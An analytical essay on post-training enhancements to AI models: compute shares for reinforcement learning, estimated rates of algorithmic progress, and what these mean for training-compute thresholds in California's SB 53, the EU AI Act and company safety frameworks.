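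Ord is right that Epoch's split overstates what training contributes at a fixed length. But training may also be what enables a model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, which is a problem for his own split. Neither analysis tests how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done with that many. If it would have gained nothing, the 28 points on MATH depend on both the training and the tokens, and there is no single correct way to divide them. The two splits also use different units, since Epoch's is in multiples of compute and Ord's is in percentage points. Both rely on one pair of models from one company, and how those models are related is a guess.

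The cost of the improvement is easier to determine than its cause. Most of the improvement disappears without the longer answers, and the user pays for those tokens on every question. Verification in the 2023 survey had the same drawback.

### How much compute does post-training take now?

Estimates of post-training's share are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites this and includes a guess that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. This guess seems to contradict Epoch's figure of under 20%, which also covers o3.

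Much of the conflict may come from the units. Epoch's figure is extra training compute as a share of the plain model's. The guess about o3 is in chip time and allows for the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, in which chips perform fewer operations per hour because they spend much of their time generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric mean of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning takes between 2.3 and 7 times as much chip time as one in pretraining. A run that adds 20% in operations would then add between about 45% and 145% in chip time. Both estimates of o3 could therefore be roughly right, though both come from outside OpenAI.

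According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, its next flagship model, than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

Anthropic has released several figures on its compute in 2026, but they don't show how it was divided between the two stages of training. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three public metrics. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported that about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research during one week in July. Safety research can involve either stage of training, so this figure doesn't show the balance between them. Anthropic has also said that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than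 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, but gives no breakdown.

In theory, reinforcement learning should take more compute per bit of information learned as developers train models on longer tasks. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares how much information a model can learn from each token. Late in pretraining, each token supplies about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a task that ends in success or failure, the model gets at most one bit for the whole attempt. That is about 30,000 times less information per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and about 3 million times less for an attempt of a million tokens.

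Ord says these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A grader can give partial credit, and one bit about whether a proof works may be far more useful to the user than many bits about the wording of an old forum comment. The argument explains why reinforcement learning might need a large budget, but it can't be used to predict how much a given budget will achieve.

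Ord also assumed that the growth of pretraining had stalled, which would make a rise in post-training's share almost inevitable. More recent data complicate this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). From that record, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so post-training cannot be the cause. Developers may be spending more on both stages, in which case post-training's share need not rise.

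### An experiment on dividing the budget

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute. They used chess because training runs take little compute and a computer can check every move. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play that served as chains of thought, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

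Researchers pretrained models of four sizes, saved copies of each at many points, and started reinforcement learning from each copy. An earlier copy leaves more of the budget for reinforcement learning but starts out playing worse. When the budget was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% in the smallest model.

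Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters and T is its number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Better pretraining lowers L, which raises R at any given C_RL, and a larger T also makes R climb faster as C_RL grows. According to the fitted formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

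These percentages are shares of the total compute budget. The 2023 survey reported compute relative to pretraining alone, and on that scale 20% and 28% become roughly 25% and 39%. The shares are also based on counts of operations, so shares of chip time could be quite different.

The best split also depends on the goal. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pretraining and later gains, but the experiment did not include a calculation of its best split. The largest budget in the chess calculations, 10^21 FLOP, is less than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. Given these limits, the rising trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

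### Cheap techniques and large budgets

"Post-training is cheap" can mean that a useful enhancement costs little compared with pretraining, or that leading developers spend little on post-training overall. The 2023 survey supports the first claim, because each technique typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. It did not measure developers' total spending, though readers could easily mistake the 1% figure for that.

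Newer evidence suggests that post-training is not a small expense for leading developers. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for one reasoning model as for its predecessor, then relied more on post-training for GPT-5. Post-training's exact share of training cost is uncertain, but 1% is no longer a sensible default for a frontier model.

None of this shows that useful enhancements have become expensive. In the chess formula, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points, so a developer who uses a tenth as much compute loses only the points from the last increase. If reasoning training for language models works similarly, the early gains take little compute, but a company that wants the best model will still need far more for the later ones. But the early gains require a good pretrained model. Shen and colleagues found that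 reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weak one.

### The cost of finding out what works

The costs so far exclude the research needed to find a technique, including work on the many ideas that fail. Denain and Wu estimated the share of AI companies' research and development compute spending that goes into the final training runs of released models, including both pretraining and post-training. Their estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates were 22.6% and 12.3% over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

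For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent more than nine on other research compute, and MiniMax spent between three and four. That other spending also covered pretraining research, so it is not just the cost of discovering post-training techniques. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

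More recent accounts are consistent with this, but they don't report final training runs separately. According to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Developing new methods may also be taking more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations, but no post-training ones, and found that the compute required doubled every year among those that took significant resources to develop.

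A company that copies a proven technique can skip much of this expense by reading the published papers or training on a stronger model's answers, as Orca's developers did. One would therefore expect companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

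## What does cheap improvement after training mean for forecasts and regulation?

Davidson and colleagues argued that a model's abilities can still improve after pretraining ends. They thought GPT-4, or Meta's open model Llama 2, might become much more capable in some areas with only minor changes to the model itself. A forecast that counts only bigger and more efficient pretraining runs therefore misses part of the progress.

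Davidson and colleagues based their case for further improvement mostly on extrapolation from the literature. Researchers had kept improving on one another's techniques and had combined them for larger gains. Bigger models also often gained more from the same technique, so an enhancement that fails on today's models may work on the next generation. Davidson and colleagues didn't expect every technique to keep improving. Majority voting, for example, is such an obvious way to pick among answers that there may not be a much better one. They saw more room for improvement in tools, prompting, agent designs and model-generated fine-tuning data.

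Figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026 support the argument. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. The test settings differed between models, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

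Pretraining progress can also overstate gains in capability. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, but measured capability did not accelerate to match.

### What a forecast would need

Davidson and colleagues could not turn their argument into a forecast because they had no yearly rate of improvement, no ceiling on the total gain, and no rule for combining gains from different techniques. Depending on that rule, five techniques that each gain a factor of 5 could together gain anything from a factor of 5, if the gains overlapped completely, to a factor of 3,125, if they multiplied.

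Two researchers who give their names as Eli and Joel tried to fill the gap for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk assessment. They wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its developer releases its weights (parameters) or a thief steals them, since other people can then keep improving it. They extended the 2023 analysis to estimate how the CEG grows over time.

They estimated rates but called them very rough, and mainly concluded that the data were insufficient. Many of the inputs were guesses. The forecast also relied on an "average task" that they could not define well, which is a serious problem when gains vary so much between tasks. They recommended running experiments on how well enhancements combine, and testing models directly on benchmarks for dangerous skills instead of using the CEG. The second recommendation is sound, because a regulator worried about bioweapons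 has little use for an average over tasks.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Published estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given result falls each year differ in what they count. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that it fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well models predict text, so their figure covers pretraining and leaves out almost everything in the 2023 survey. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a factor of about 6 a year, based on the benchmark scores of finished models, which include any gains from post-training.

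The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher estimated how much less training compute later models needed to match a score that an earlier model had reached. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year. An average weighted by his own judgment gave a factor of 60.

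| Estimate | What it includes | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, to 2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Finished models | 6× | 15 months |
| Scher | Catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 7–10 months |

There are good reasons to doubt that 16 to 60 is a general rate of progress. Small models often learn from larger ones, as Orca did, but the larger model's training compute is not counted. Newer models may also have been trained on material that resembles the tests, and reasoning models use more compute per answer, which is not included in training compute. Each trend line is based on few models, many with uncertain compute. Scher himself expected a rate of about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

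Like the CEG, a yearly rate can depend on the scale at which it is measured. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep this distortion small. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data.

None of these figures measures the effect of post-training alone. The two estimates use different periods and different measures of performance, so dividing 6 by 3 does not give a valid factor of 2 for post-training.

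### Proposals for evaluation and regulation

Davidson and colleagues proposed that evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They wanted developers to add a safety buffer by starting protective measures before the model reaches the level judged dangerous, and to monitor how customers use and modify their models. They also proposed extending regulation beyond large training runs, because a regulator that watches only those will not notice a cheap enhancement.

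Later evidence supports the lower bound. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that standard evaluations cap the compute an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes its measured capability. A model can therefore look weaker than it is even before anyone invents a new technique.

Davidson and colleagues say monitoring could reduce the need for a buffer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can inspect inputs and outputs, restrict features or limit how often customers use it. These measures don't work for models whose weights are public, so the buffer matters most for those models.

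### Can training compute still rank models?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still defend training compute as a first filter, because a regulator can calculate it before a model is trained and a developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. Models above the threshold would then be evaluated to determine which safeguards they need.

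Heim and Koessler respond to the 2023 study by arguing that some enhancements work better on larger models. If everyone applies the same techniques, all models improve and the largest stay ahead. Training compute would then still rank models by risk, even though a given amount would yield more capability than before. To account for this, a regulator could lower the threshold by roughly a factor of ten, as a buffer measured in "equivalent pre-training compute".

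The ranking holds only if models receive similar enhancements. GPT-4.5 and o3 did not, and GPT-4.5 performed worse despite its better pretraining. Heim and Koessler also cite the 2023 study for their doubt that enhancements can let a model match one with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. But the study concluded that enhancements can improve performance as much as one or two orders of magnitude more training compute would, at least on particular benchmarks.

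A tenfold buffer would not last long either. At the rates in the table, better algorithms would use it up in between seven months and two years, so a regulator would have to keep revising the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect thresholds to need updating, though they see reasons to raise them as well as lower them.

They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Assuming that fine-tuning takes little compute was reasonable in 2024, but reasoning training has since made it a poor assumption for frontier models. Their practical objection, that developers may fine-tune one model many times and measuring every version would be a heavy burden, has held up better.

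### The case for looking beyond the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules for individual models become less effective as more capability comes from what people do with a finished model. They work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They consider gains from more compute per answer, scaffolds, specialised fine-tuning, and restricted assets such as classified data. They exclude standard post-training, so their category is narrower than the 2023 study's.

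One of their examples is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched the much larger o3-mini by generating and combining many answers. Another is a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a 2025 hacking campaign. Building a good scaffold takes skill, but anyone can copy a published one.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can do. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software flaw, relied on a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best model. They want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them, so their position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the papers' titles suggest.

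Goemans and colleagues also answer the objection that the alternatives are premature. There are too many companies building on AI models to supervise them all, and monitoring cloud customers raises problems under privacy law. The researchers concede these difficulties but argue for preparing anyway. Their most practical suggestion is that evaluators estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than seek the model's absolute limit.

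They cite the 2023 study for their claim that specialised datasets can bring gains equal to scaling pretraining compute "by a factor of 1000", but the study gives this figure little support. The only estimate in it that fits is 1,700, for Minerva's cleaned data on the MATH benchmark. That estimate comes from the same kind of extrapolation as the implausible 1,200,000, and the direct comparison supports only "above 67". InstructGPT's 3,900 is no better support, because it measures the effect of human feedback. Minerva also learned from scientific papers and web pages, so its results are weak evidence about classified data.

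### What the law counts

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version as a light-touch approach focused on transparency. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Heim and Koessler recommended the opposite approach to counting these later operations.

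The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release in that total. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

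A large reinforcement-learning run can trigger both sets of rules. If a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and spends another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total exceeds California's threshold. A typical fine-tune from the 2023 survey is far too small to matter. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU's one-third test requires about 3.3 × 10^24, while a fine-tune at 1% of pretraining takes 10^23. Even Minerva's fine-tune, at 10%, would fall short. A scaffold adds no training compute, so it cannot trigger a training-compute threshold, however much it improves the model.

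Large training runs can also fall below regulatory thresholds. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are under California's compute threshold even with reinforcement learning counted, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits algorithmic progress in general, so his statement does not show how much post-training contributed. It also allows for exceptions, and the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have exceeded the threshold.

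In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10^26 operations on its own can miss capable models. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

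Lowering the threshold covers models trained more efficiently, but it still misses scaffolds. Limiting pretraining alone could make matters worse. Kaplan warns that it might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic proposes also evaluating the finished model's capabilities.

### Buffers in company safety frameworks

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, the US state measures that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to publish a safety framework, so its effect depends largely on what companies put in theirs.

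Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, included a buffer. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic wanted the buffer to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, but it planned to evaluate models only after every fourfold increase. A model just short of its next evaluation could already have used up almost a factor of 4, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for anything else, including improvements made after training. The typical enhancement in the 2023 survey was worth a factor of 5 to 30.

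Anthropic accounted for enhancements mainly by repeating its evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, explaining that it used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning and elicitation. The missing metric is the yearly rate of improvement that the 2023 study could not provide. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also used a calendar interval, set at three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for testing with the best scaffolds then available, which follows the study's first proposal but does not cover scaffolds invented later.

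The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to the study's safety buffer. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for tests that didn't show a model's full capability. The code lets the companies decide how large the margin should be.

Whether six months between tests is safe depends on the rate of improvement. A threefold annual gain amounts to 1.7-fold in six months, while a 60-fold annual gain amounts to 7.7-fold, more than Anthropic's original buffer. An existing model would gain less, because better pretraining algorithms help only new models. Retesting also helps only if the developer can still restrict the model. Once the weights are public, the buffer has to cover every enhancement anyone will ever apply.
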